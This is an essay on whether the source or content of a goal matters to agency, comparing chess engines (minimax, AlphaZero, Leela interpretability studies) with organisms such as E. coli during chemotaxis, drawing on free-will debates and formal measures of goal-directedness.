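# Playing Chess and Staying Alive: Does the Goal Matter to Whether Something Is an Agent?

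## The comparison between a chess program and a living thing

An agent is something that selects among possible actions in pursuit of a goal. Human beings are the standard example, but arguments about what else counts often discuss chess programs and living things in general. A chess program selects moves that tend to win, because programmers gave it that objective. A living thing behaves in ways that tend to keep it alive and reproducing, because natural selection favoured ancestors that behaved that way. Some philosophers and scientists hold that either both are agents or neither is. Others hold that staying alive is a special kind of goal, or that natural selection is a special way of acquiring one.

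Two terms help distinguish these objections. The *content* of a goal is the outcome to be achieved, such as checkmate or staying alive. The *source* of a goal is the process that gave it to the system, such as programming, training, natural selection or upbringing.

The claim that living things are goal-directed is hardly controversial, as Quanta Magazine (2026) observed, but biologists still disagree about whether to call them agents. One worry is that the word might bring ideas of design or vitalism (the doctrine that a special force animates living matter) back into biology.

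### One comparison, two conclusions

David McAllester, a professor of artificial intelligence, used a chess program to defend free will in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), a short post on the blog Computational Complexity. A chess program works out the consequences of each move it considers. The calculation is deterministic, so it can produce only one move, but the program still has options until it finishes. "The computer could move pawn to king four" is true if "could" means that the move is legal. McAllester saw no difference between the program's situation and his own when he has two options and has not yet decided. If being free means having options, then a deterministic system can be free.

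That makes him a compatibilist, someone who thinks free will can exist even if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists usually argue that freedom needs only something a deterministic system can have, such as the power to act on one's own wants without hindrance.

Several of the blog's readers were unpersuaded. One suggested asking whether a submarine can swim, hinting that the dispute is about a word. Another objected that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it has the "option" of going one way or another and its angle and velocity "choose" the path. This is a serious problem for the definition McAllester ends with, on which being free is simply having options. It is less of a problem for the description he starts from, because a program compares the consequences of each move and nothing in a rock does that. Someone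 else proposed a program that picks at random whenever two moves score equally, and asked whether choice plus unpredictability would be enough for free will. It is hard to see why it would be, since unpredictability depends on what the observer knows, as noted in another comment, and a chess program is already unpredictable to anyone who does not know its parameters.

John McCarthy (2000), a founder of artificial intelligence, had already worked out a more careful version of "could". He imagined cutting the output lines of one component of a deterministic system and letting an outsider send any signals down them. The component *can* bring about a result if some sequence of signals would bring it about, regardless of what the component will actually send. In McCarthy's toy example, a component sends a 2 at the first step, which moves its neighbour from state 0 to state 2, and the neighbour's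 state never falls after that. If the component had sent a 1, the neighbour would have gone to state 1. So the component can put its neighbour in state 1 but won't, although nothing in the system is random. McCarthy thought that a program that decides by reasoning should apply this notion to itself, since it has not yet computed what it will do. On his scale, a car has no free will, a chess program has a minimal kind because it considers alternatives, and a human has a lot.

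Twelve years after McAllester, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He was criticizing Tom Clark, who writes about free will for the website Naturalism.org. In *What Should We Tell People About Free Will?*, Clark (2015) had argued that people remain free under determinism in one important sense, because their actions depend mostly on their own beliefs, desires and intentions, and so are up to them and not to someone else.

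In *A philosopher tries to rescue free will* (2017), on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne replied that chess computers also have beliefs, desires and intentions in a sense, because they respond to an opponent's moves and have an "adaptive" goal, beating the human player. He found no substantive difference between the wiring that programmers give a computer and the wiring that evolution and experience give a human. In a single sentence, he dismissed subjective feeling as a reason to credit humans with a freedom that machines lack. To him, "our choices are up to us" is true only in the trivial sense that one Macintosh controls its own output and not another's. He wanted philosophers to leave free will alone and work out what determinism implies for the courts, which he thought should rehabilitate and deter offenders and give up retribution.

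Coyne's question about computers was rhetorical, but one reader answered that they do have free will, though much less than humans, because their range of behaviour is much narrower. Clark also replied. He declined the label of compatibilist, but he thought Coyne had missed a distinction that exists within determinism, between choosing on the basis of what one wants and being forced by somebody else. His article had already complained that Coyne "overlooks the agent" and attributes all the decision-making to physical laws and earlier conditions. Another reader imagined that DNA had directly given them a strong preference for vanilla ice cream, and still felt that picking vanilla would be "my" choice.

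McAllester and Coyne were addressing different worries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) separates two ways in which determinism seems to threaten freedom. It seems to leave nobody able to do otherwise, and to stop anybody from being the ultimate source of what they do. McAllester's reading of "could" responds to the first worry, but he doesn't discuss where the program's objective came from. Coyne raises the second worry when he insists that none of our personality is up to us. Someone could accept everything McAllester wrote about legal moves and still find Coyne's worry compelling.

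### The parity argument

Neither man set out the comparison as a formal argument. The steps below give a rough version of it, with agency in place of free will.

1. Programmers gave the chess program its goal, and natural selection gave the organism its goal. Neither system chose the process.
2. Programming and natural selection are alike in the respect that matters, because each settles what the system will pursue before the system does anything.
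3. What the goal is about, checkmate or survival, makes no difference to whether the system is an agent.
4. So either both systems are agents or neither is.

The conclusion is that either the chess program and the organism are both agents or neither is. Choosing between these requires a further claim, either that a chess program plainly is an agent or that it plainly is not. On the question of freedom, McAllester adds that the chess program is free and Coyne adds that it is not, and nothing in the steps of the argument favours either of them. Coyne's text gives no reason to think that a chess computer lacks freedom except determinism, which compatibilists can accept. He would therefore find it hard to answer the reader who simply said yes, the computer is free.

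Critics can dispute the claim that programming and selection are alike in the relevant way. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, distinguishes a system whose own organisation generates its norms from one whose apparent goal comes from a designer or an observer. A living thing continually produces and repairs the parts it depends on, and a part has a function to the extent that it helps keep that organisation going. Conventional machines still depend mainly on people for their repair and their goals. If this is right, an organism's goals may not come from natural selection in the way a program's goals come from its programmer, even though selection produced the organism.

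A different objection came up under Coyne's post, in an exchange about the origin of the human appetite for revenge. One reader insisted that natural selection has no foresight, and another replied that selecting traits for their consequences doesn't require foresight. Both are correct. Programming does differ from natural selection, since a programmer can have checkmate in mind, but the parity argument disputes that this difference bears on whether their products are agents.

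The claim about content has its own difficulty, because the content of an organism's goal is less obvious than it looks. Selection keeps or discards variants according to how well they leave descendants, but an organism need not pursue or represent that standard. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which holds that selection has directed living things at survival, growth and reproduction, gives the example of an organism that spits out a berry. The response stands in for selection, which would otherwise have eliminated organisms that swallow poison. The organism's goal here could be survival, or just getting the berry out. The parity argument requires the organism to have some goal, but "survival" may be the theorist's summary of many smaller ones.

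The argument also depends on the unstated premise that no other difference between the two systems matters. Someone can accept the first three steps but reject the conclusion by denying this premise. The philosopher Christian List denies it in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), where he distinguishes humans from chess computers on the ground that the computer's behaviour can be explained equally well without treating it as an agent. McCarthy's scale suggests a milder objection. Perhaps both systems are agents, but one so slightly that "both are agents" tells us very little.

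### Agency, ownership and responsibility

Coyne grants chess computers beliefs, desires and intentions, at least inside quotation marks. If an agent is something that selects among possible actions in pursuit of a goal, he has more or less granted that they are agents. He denies that anyone's choices are up to them in more than a trivial sense, and his concern is punishment. Whether something is an agent, whether its choices are up to it and whether it should be punished are separate questions, but writers on machines often conflate them. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of common claims about AI, defines agency as requiring an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. It argues that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense because they get their "intentions"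 from outside and behave deterministically. A defender of parity between machines and organisms will answer that organisms' goals also come from outside, through natural selection.

Whether something is an agent depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, in the broadest sense, anything that causes anything is an agent, while the standard conception in philosophy reserves the word for beings that can act intentionally. Selecting among possible actions in pursuit of a goal involves more than causing something, but does not by itself require full intentional action. The entry also describes a "minimal" conception, due to Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent must regulate its own dealings with its environment and maintain itself through metabolism. Bacteria meet these requirements, but present artificial systems do not. The parity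 argument therefore fails by definition on this conception, because even very simple organisms have the intrinsic goal of continuing to exist. A critic can fairly ask why self-maintenance should be part of the definition.

A further question is whether a system's choices are its own or merely the working out of someone else's purpose. Philosophers have discussed this mostly for people, under the name of autonomy, and they disagree about whether the source and content of a person's attitudes matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), "coherentist" accounts hold that a person governs herself when her motive fits her own point of view on the action, for instance her desires about which of her desires should move her. It doesn't matter how she came by that point of view or what it contains. Coherentism therefore removes one objection to treating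 the program and the organism alike, that the program's goal came from someone else. It doesn't make the program's moves its own, however, because a conventional chess program has no view about whether it should want to win. Rival accounts give more weight to a person's past. On those accounts, if someone's education took away her ability to question her own attitudes, her "programmers" govern her. Incompatibilists go further and hold that any complete causal explanation from outside her control defeats self-government, which would count against the organism and the program alike.

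Moral responsibility requires still more than agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that most people regard non-human animals and very young children as agents, but not as morally responsible ones. A child can cause an outcome without being to blame for it. Ownership isn't enough for responsibility either, because a person might govern herself perfectly well and be unable to tell right from wrong. McCarthy explicitly set aside credit and blame. Coyne's proposals for the courts are about responsibility, and one could accept all of them whether or not one thinks a chess program is an agent.

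### Separating the source from the content

Someone who judges that an animal is an agent and a chess program is not might base that judgement on the source of the goal or on its content. They might equally base it on learning, since many animals change with experience, while a conventional chess program applies the same scoring rule in its thousandth game as in its first. The animal also has a body that needs food, whereas the program can run on any suitable computer, and the animal may feel something. One of Coyne's readers thought that feelings of desire make humans no freer than a computer but do arguably make them "willful". Because the usual comparison involves all these differences at once, it is a poor test of any one of them.

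The obvious remedy is to vary the source of the goal and its content separately. This gives four combinations, and five cases fit them reasonably well.

| | Goal: chess | Goal: survival |
|---|---|---|
| **Source: design** | A chess program choosing a move | A robot built to keep its sleeping owner alive; machines built to keep themselves running |
| **Source: natural selection** | A person who puts chess before having children | A bacterium swimming towards food |

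The chess program and the self-maintaining machines were both designed, but they have different goals. Those machines share the goal of survival with the bacterium, whose goal comes from natural selection rather than design. These comparisons are only approximate. The robot's task is to preserve someone else, and its own survival is a means to that. Natural selection also only partly explains the human chess player's goal, because it shaped the brain but the player learned chess through upbringing and practice.

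Three more cases do not fit neatly. Simulated creatures can get their goals from selection inside a world that programmers wrote, which puts them in both rows. A chess robot that works out a reason to stay switched on belongs in both columns, because it pursues chess for its own sake (a final goal) and survival only as a means to more chess (an instrumental goal). A person designed to perform one particular act belongs in the row for design, but the act need not be related to chess or survival, and she has the body, learning and feelings that the chess program lacks.

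## A chess program choosing a move

A conventional chess program's designers gave it the goal of winning at chess, and anyone with the code can find where that goal is specified. The program has three main parts. One lists the legal moves in a position, another searches through the positions those moves lead to, and a third scores positions. The scoring rule is the program's *objective function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number that the system's choices tend to maximize.

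A win has the highest score and a loss the lowest. But a program can't search from an ordinary position to the end of every possible game, so it stops after a certain number of moves and estimates how good the position is. Traditionally, the estimate starts with the pieces left on the board, with a pawn worth 1, a knight 3 and a queen 9.

### Minimax

Suppose the program plays White, the two sides have equal pieces, and the search covers one move by White and one reply by Black. White has two promising moves.

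| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a pawn | Black captures the queen | −8 |
| Queen takes a pawn | Black overlooks the capture | +1 |
| Pawn attacks a knight | Black moves the knight away | 0 |
| Pawn attacks a knight | Black leaves the knight where it is | +2 |

The −8 is for winning a pawn and losing a queen, and the +2 includes some credit for the threat to the knight. *Minimax* means choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Black wants White's score to be low, so taking the pawn is worth −8, the smaller of −8 and +1, and attacking the knight is worth 0, the smaller of 0 and +2. The program is playing White, so it chooses the larger value and attacks the knight. In a deeper tree, it repeats this at every level, taking the minimum where Black is to move and the maximum where White is, until it has a value for each move it could make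 now.

The goal of winning affects this calculation only through the scores at the ends of the branches. If we multiply every score by −1, the same search through the same list of moves will play a game in which both sides try to lose. Taking the pawn is now worth the smaller of +8 and −1, which is −1, and attacking the knight is worth the smaller of 0 and −2, which is −2. So the program takes the pawn and gives its queen away. If an agent is something that selects among possible actions in pursuit of a goal, it is hard to see how one version could be an agent and the other not.

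### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, does not use the piece values. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess and a score for each finished game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and it learned the rest by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero, currently the strongest neural chess engine, uses the same method. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes this method step by step.

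The engine has a neural network with two outputs. The value output predicts the result of the game from the current position, and the policy output gives each legal move a probability. During self-play, a tree search uses both outputs. It visits a move more often if the policy output gives it a high probability or if the positions that follow have good predicted results, and the engine plays the most visited move. After the game, training adjusts the value output towards the actual result. It also adjusts the policy output towards the proportions in which the search visited the moves, so that the network learns to predict which moves a search would visit most.

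The value output scores positions, as counting pieces does in a minimax program, but no programmer wrote down what makes a position good. The programmers set the goal only by choosing the three numbers for a finished game. If they had swapped +1 and −1, the same training should have produced an engine that plays to lose.

The engine can also run with its search switched off, playing whichever move has the highest probability in the policy output. The network then processes the position once and never evaluates the positions its moves would lead to. It still plays well, but it is much harder to say where the goal is, because the engine never compares the predicted result of one move with that of another. Perhaps a network like this has no goal and has only learned what good moves look like.

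### Look-ahead inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility on Leela's policy output, with the search switched off. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million adjustable numbers. Each layer has a separate set of internal values, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

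The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those, and the ones Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about the third move while it is choosing the first.

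One experiment used activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered which move was best. They ran the network on the changed position and copied the activations of a single square into a run on the original position. If this makes the network less likely to choose the correct move, that square held information the choice depended on. Copying the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in one of the middle layers, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the landing square of the first move and the square the researchers had altered, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

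The researchers then looked at the network's attention heads, the components that carry information between squares. One head often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and did more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Finally, they trained a small model to predict the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of model trained on a network with random weights.

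This is good evidence that the network represents its later moves and uses them to choose its current one. But the puzzles were unusually hard, and the experiments followed only one line of play, so they could not show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was faint. He also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela was about evenly split between two first moves. Disrupting the information about the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start on the other, as one would expect if it were weighing the two. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

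Sandmann and his colleagues worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, it would have played the winning move at an earlier layer but chose a different move at the end. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers replaced the winning move with a safer one. Most of the puzzles (87%) involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from guarding against the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

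The objective did not cause the policy's mistakes. In these same positions, the search that Leela learns to imitate puts 93% of its visits on the winning move, and the network's own value output rated the position after the winning move higher in 97% of cases. Assuming that the network wants to win is therefore a poor way to predict the policy output in these positions, but a good way to predict the full engine, which finds the winning moves when it has enough time to search.

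### Christian List's reason for excluding the chess computer

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List gives three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, or different courses of action it could take. And it must have causal control, which means that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Without them it would not have acted that way, and with them it would have done the same in other similar circumstances.

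To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether its behaviour is best explained by assuming that it does. He takes this method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything that is usefully predictable in this way is an intentional system. List is more of a realist, and regards the explanation's success as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in.

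A minimax program seems to meet the conditions for agency rather well. Its representation of the board could serve as its beliefs, and its ranking of outcomes as its desires. List argues that a deterministic system can have alternative possibilities at the level of agency, because a description of its beliefs and goals may leave several actions open even if a full description of its circuits leaves only one. The program also seems to have causal control over its moves, since reversing the scores made it give away its queen, while running it with the original scores on a different computer would not change its move.

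List nevertheless denies that a chess computer has free will. We can describe it as considering the legal moves and choosing the best, but we can also describe it as a fixed map from each position to the next, without mentioning choices or goals. List thinks the second description explains the computer's behaviour just as adequately, and by some standards more simply, so attributing free will would be an over-interpretation. He says the same about a thermostat. For humans, in contrast, he thinks explanations in terms of choice are often indispensable.

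List's reason doesn't depend on the goal being chess. If the objective function scored the charge in the computer's battery instead, a fixed map from states to actions would still be available. His reason therefore doesn't support the view that survival is a special goal.

It's also not obvious that the map explains the program equally well. Written out as a table, the map would need an entry for every legal position, and chess has more than 10^44 of them. Someone who had been adding a billion entries a second since the Big Bang would have about 4 × 10^26 by now, so the table exists only in the mathematical sense.

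A minimax program's code defines the map in a few pages, so List could reply that the map doesn't have to be a table. But the code defines the map using the objective function, since the next position is the one with the best score. In a footnote, List raises the worry that if we need the objective function to state the rule, we have not really eliminated the language of choice. The fixed map is therefore either impossibly long or defined in terms of the goal.

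The policy network offers a way out of this dilemma. Its 109 million numbers define a map from positions to moves without any reference to winning, and they fit on an ordinary computer, but nobody could read them and learn why Leela sacrificed a knight. List accepts that if a system is too complex for non-intentional explanations to be feasible in practice, the case for treating it as a choice-making agent is as good as it is for humans. By that standard, a modern neural engine has a better claim to being an agent than the simple program he describes, even though both have the same goal. This isn't conclusive, because the preference for safe moves that Sandmann and his colleagues identified explains some of Leela's mistakes better than attributing wants to it does.

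Even for the simple program, List's argument gives us a reason to withhold the word "agent" but doesn't prove that the program isn't one. If a good intentional explanation is only evidence of agency, then an equally good rival explanation just removes that evidence.

### McCarthy's simple free will

List counts it against the chess computer that a map *could* describe it. John McCarthy thought the important question was whether the program actually works like a map. In his view a system has "simple deterministic free will" if it works out the consequences of alternative actions and then does the one whose consequences it prefers. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, wrote the choice between two actions as a formula, which in slightly simplified form is:

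Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

Here *s* is the present situation and Result(a, s) is the situation that action *a* would lead to. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers more money and can choose between an action that leaves him with two million dollars and one that leaves him with one million. The formula includes a preference but does not restrict what the preference is for. McCarthy explicitly left a theory of preferences to others.

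Chess programs satisfy the formula, so they have this kind of free will, but McCarthy thought most animals don't. A frog that flicks out its tongue at a fly reacts to what it sees without comparing catching the fly with leaving it alone. A blink reflex that protects the eye doesn't involve free will either, but deciding whether to push through some bushes would if one weighed the danger to one's eyes against the advantages. McCarthy therefore granted free will to a program that only plays a game while denying it to much of the behaviour that helps animals survive. His guesses about animals may well be wrong, and he proposed an experiment with apes that could show this, but such a mistake would not affect the definition.

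McCarthy's test case for the role of structure was a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The usual program considers its choices. Another program could make the same moves by looking up each position in a table, and it would have no free will. The computer scientist Ken Thompson had already built such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. So two programs can make the same moves even though only one of them chooses.

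Thompson filled in his tables by working backwards from finished games, so a computer did examine the consequences of the moves, only earlier. McCarthy could say that the program that built the table made the comparisons, not the program that reads it. That seems right, but it makes free will depend on when a calculation takes place, which some people will find too slight a difference to matter.

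The experiments on Leela are relevant because its policy network could have turned out to be a compressed table. McCarthy observed that practice often replaces comparing consequences with an automatic response, and training a network to imitate a search sounds like a case of that. Jenner and his colleagues found that the network still does some look-ahead. Cruz's result matters even more for McCarthy's definition, which requires alternatives as well as foresight. But in the puzzles where the last layers override the winning move, the network works out a good line and then plays something else, which is not what the formula describes.

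McCarthy thought that chess programs choose differently from people. In his earlier essay, he pointed out that a typical program reduces each move to a score and compares only the scores, while a human player compares the consequences in detail. A human may also think about the whole set of available moves, for example to leave the opponent with few good ones. These differences concern how a system chooses, and a program could adopt the human methods without any change of goal.

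### A Bayesian test: agents and devices

List's test requires a judgement about when one explanation is clearly superior to another. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a judgement of this kind into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system, using only its inputs and outputs. A *device* follows a rule that takes inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and mostly takes the actions that best achieve it, with occasional slips. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

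P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device. Since the observer doesn't know which goal an agent would have, A is a weighted average over possible goals *u*:

A = Σ w(u) × P(behaviour | the system pursues u)

D is a similar average over possible rules. The weights w(u) add up to 1 and represent how plausible each goal is before the observer has seen anything.

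Orseau and his colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each had a weight of 1/4. Under the device rules, the next step depended on the last step and whatever was directly in front. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured "device" by more than a hundred million to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the calculation still favoured "agent", because simple reactions would rarely have got it there.

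The content of a goal matters at two points in this test. One is the list of goals, which included the four balloons but not avoiding walls. The test classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, though Orseau and his colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. The test showed only that a simple rule explained the triangle's path better than a desire for any of the balloons did.

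The goal also affects the starting weights. For an unlimited list of goals, Orseau and his colleagues suggest giving a goal that takes *n* bits to describe a weight of 2^(−n), so that simpler goals start out more plausible. A goal whose description is ten bits longer then starts with a weight 1,024 times smaller. If each move the system makes is twice as likely under that goal as it would be if the system were a device, each move doubles the odds in favor of the goal, and ten more moves make up for the smaller weight.

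On this approach, what a goal is about can affect how much behaviour we need to see before we call a system an agent, but it can't permanently disqualify the system. It isn't obvious whether chess or survival would require less, because either goal can be made short to describe by choosing a language with the right built-in word, such as "checkmate" for winning at chess or "metabolism" for staying alive.

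Orseau and his colleagues discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, whose policy network can play well without any search. A description of this network as a device is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it takes very few words to say that it wants to win at Go. They conclude that there may be strong reason to take the intentional stance even toward an entirely reactive system, which is the opposite of McCarthy's view about lookup tables.

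List's footnote cites this work, and a version of his worry appears in its mathematics. If the possible devices include every computer program, then one of them is a planner with a goal written into it, which behaves exactly as the agent does. The agent hypothesis can then beat the device hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the planner. Orseau and his colleagues suggest penalizing devices for the time they take to compute, which again counts heavily against a device with a planner inside it. This is a reasonable fix, but it means that whether a chess program counts as an agent depends partly on how heavily we penalize computation time.

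### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how strongly a system's behaviour points towards a goal instead of sorting systems into agents and devices. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with *n* options it is:

MEG = max over β of E[ log p_β(action) − log(1/n) ]

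p_β is the probability of the action under a model that assumes the system tends to pick actions with higher expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. β sets the strength of that tendency. When β is zero, the model treats every action as equally likely, and as β grows, it puts almost all the probability on the best action. E is the average over what the system actually does. MEG is therefore how much better than random guessing we can predict the system's actions by assuming the goal and using the most accurate β. For a series of decisions, we add up the improvements.

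The standard example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Finding the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also assigns that move a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

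The maximum score for *n* options is log *n*. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, a program that reliably found the single best move could score up to 3.4 on that move alone, and the total could grow throughout the game. MacDermott and his colleagues interpret the number as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a larger problem leaves room for more evidence, so the higher score doesn't mean that a chess program is five times as much of an agent as the mouse.

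Reversing the sign of the utility function does not change a program's score on this measure, so a program that always finds the worst move is as goal-directed with respect to winning as one that always finds the best. (MacDermott and his colleagues mention that one could give such a program a negative score instead.) The measure also gives lower scores for easier goals. In a small grid world, the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to four and measured the best possible behaviour at each size. Its goal-directedness towards the target fell as the area grew, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. If staying alive were easy in some environment, an organism that did it perfectly would likewise score low, because of the environment rather than anything about survival itself.

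When we don't know the utility function, MEG uses whichever one best predicts the behaviour, but we still have to choose which variables it may depend on. MacDermott and his colleagues prove a result that makes this choice harder. If a system's decisions affect one variable only through another, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the later one. A chess program's moves affect the result mainly through the final position on the board, so its MEG score for final positions will be at least about as high as its score for winning. We therefore can't use MEG to determine which of the two is the program's goal, though for a minimax program we can find out by reading the code. MacDermott and his colleagues computed MEG only for small grid worlds, and they warn that it may be intractable for anything much larger.

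### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no such measure can be objective. One of their reasons is that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad goals. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. They also object that the causal models behind MEG represent one agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically, and that the calculations quickly become intractable when two agents respond to each other. This is a problem for chess, although an experimenter could get around it by fixing the opponent's program and treating it as part of the environment.

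The objection about grain seems right about behaviour, but it is weakest when applied to a designed program. AlphaZero's training scores a win as +1 whether it takes 20 moves or 120, so the training objective is to win, not to win quickly. We know this because programmers wrote the objective down. That doesn't settle what the trained network pursues, and an organism has no code in which we could look up its goal.

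*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on a *reference frame*. The paper lists four requirements for agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to what happens. It argues that whether a system meets any of these depends on a prior commitment, and the four commitments together make up the reference frame. In a chess engine, for instance, we could draw the boundary around the network alone or include the search. If the network always gives the same answer for the same position, we could call it adaptive because its move depends on the position, or not adaptive because its rule never changes.

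The content of the goal falls under the third commitment. Any system that produces outputs behaves *as if* it had some goal. A rock, for instance, could have the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that gives every outcome zero is consistent with any behaviour. So we need a principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Abel and his colleagues hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Some definitions avoid the problem by having no such principle. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), for example, adopts a deliberately weak definition on which "any goals are valid for any agent".

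If Abel and his colleagues are right, two people can disagree about whether a chess program is an agent without either being mistaken about the program. Someone who counts only goals of self-preservation as meaningful will say it isn't, and someone who counts any goal that helps predict behaviour will say it is. But their argument doesn't justify calling the choice of principle "arbitrary". They show that we need some principle, and they give examples in which different principles lead to different verdicts. This doesn't make all principles equally good, and they leave open which ones are defensible. Predictive usefulness at least has a rationale that doesn't mention any particular goal. A principle that admits only survival needs an argument for treating survival differently from other goals.

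Frame-dependence also constrains how we compare programs with organisms. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, and we can still say which of two cars is faster as long as we measure both from the same place. Likewise, we have to use the same principle to decide whether winning at chess and staying alive are meaningful goals. It would be unfair to credit an animal with a goal because the goal predicts its behaviour, but require a chess program to also have a body to maintain.

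## A bacterium swimming towards food

*Escherichia coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody wrote down a goal for it, but biologists know how it finds food almost as exactly as a programmer knows how minimax finds a move. Each cell has six to eight flagella, which are stiff, corkscrew-shaped filaments that it rotates. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight *run*. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell *tumbles*, which points it in a new direction without moving it far. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about a second and covers 35 micrometres. A tumble lasts about a tenth of a second and, in a thin liquid, turns the cell by 68 degrees on average.

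The cell can't aim its tumbles, but it reaches food by delaying its next tumble while conditions are improving, so runs towards food last longer than runs away from it. Biologists call this movement in response to chemicals *chemotaxis*, and a chemical that draws cells towards it an *attractant*.

### How the cell compares the present with the past

*Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* traces the signal from the cell's surface to its motors. Receptors in the membrane bind particular attractants, and the most common receptors bind the amino acids serine and aspartate. An empty receptor keeps the enzyme CheA active, and CheA attaches phosphate to the protein CheY. CheY with phosphate attached diffuses to the flagellar motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When an attractant binds, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues.

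With this process alone, a cell in a rich patch would rarely tumble and would soon swim out the other side. A slower process, adaptation, prevents this. The enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors, which offsets the effect of the attractant, and the enzyme CheB removes them when the concentration falls. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains that this methylation serves as a short-term memory. The binding of attractant reflects the present concentration, and the tags lag a few seconds behind it.

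Bacteria compare concentrations over time rather than between the two ends of the cell. *Twists and turns* reports that most of the species tested can detect very small percentage changes in concentration, even when the background concentration varies by a factor of 100,000 or more. Remembering past concentrations for much longer than they do would be of little use, because water molecules jostle the cell at random and can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

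In shallow gradients, a simple formula describes the comparison:

tumbling rate = usual rate × (1 − ∫ R(s) c(t − s) ds)

Here c(t − s) is the concentration the cell encountered *s* seconds ago, and R(s) is the weight given to that moment. In the measurements used in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember*, the weights are positive for the most recent moments and negative for slightly earlier ones, and they add up to almost zero. *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* uses a simplified version with a four-second memory, in which the last two seconds have exactly as much weight as the two before them, but with the opposite sign. Four cells with this memory would behave as follows, with concentrations in arbitrary units.

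| Concentration two to four seconds ago | Concentration in the last two seconds | Effect on tumbling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | Less than usual |
| 100 | 100 | None |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| 1,000 | 996 | More than usual |

The cell in the last row has nearly ten times as much attractant around it as the cell in the first, but it tumbles more because that concentration is falling. When the concentration stops changing, tumbling returns to its usual rate, however high or low the concentration is. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* calls this "perfect adaptation".

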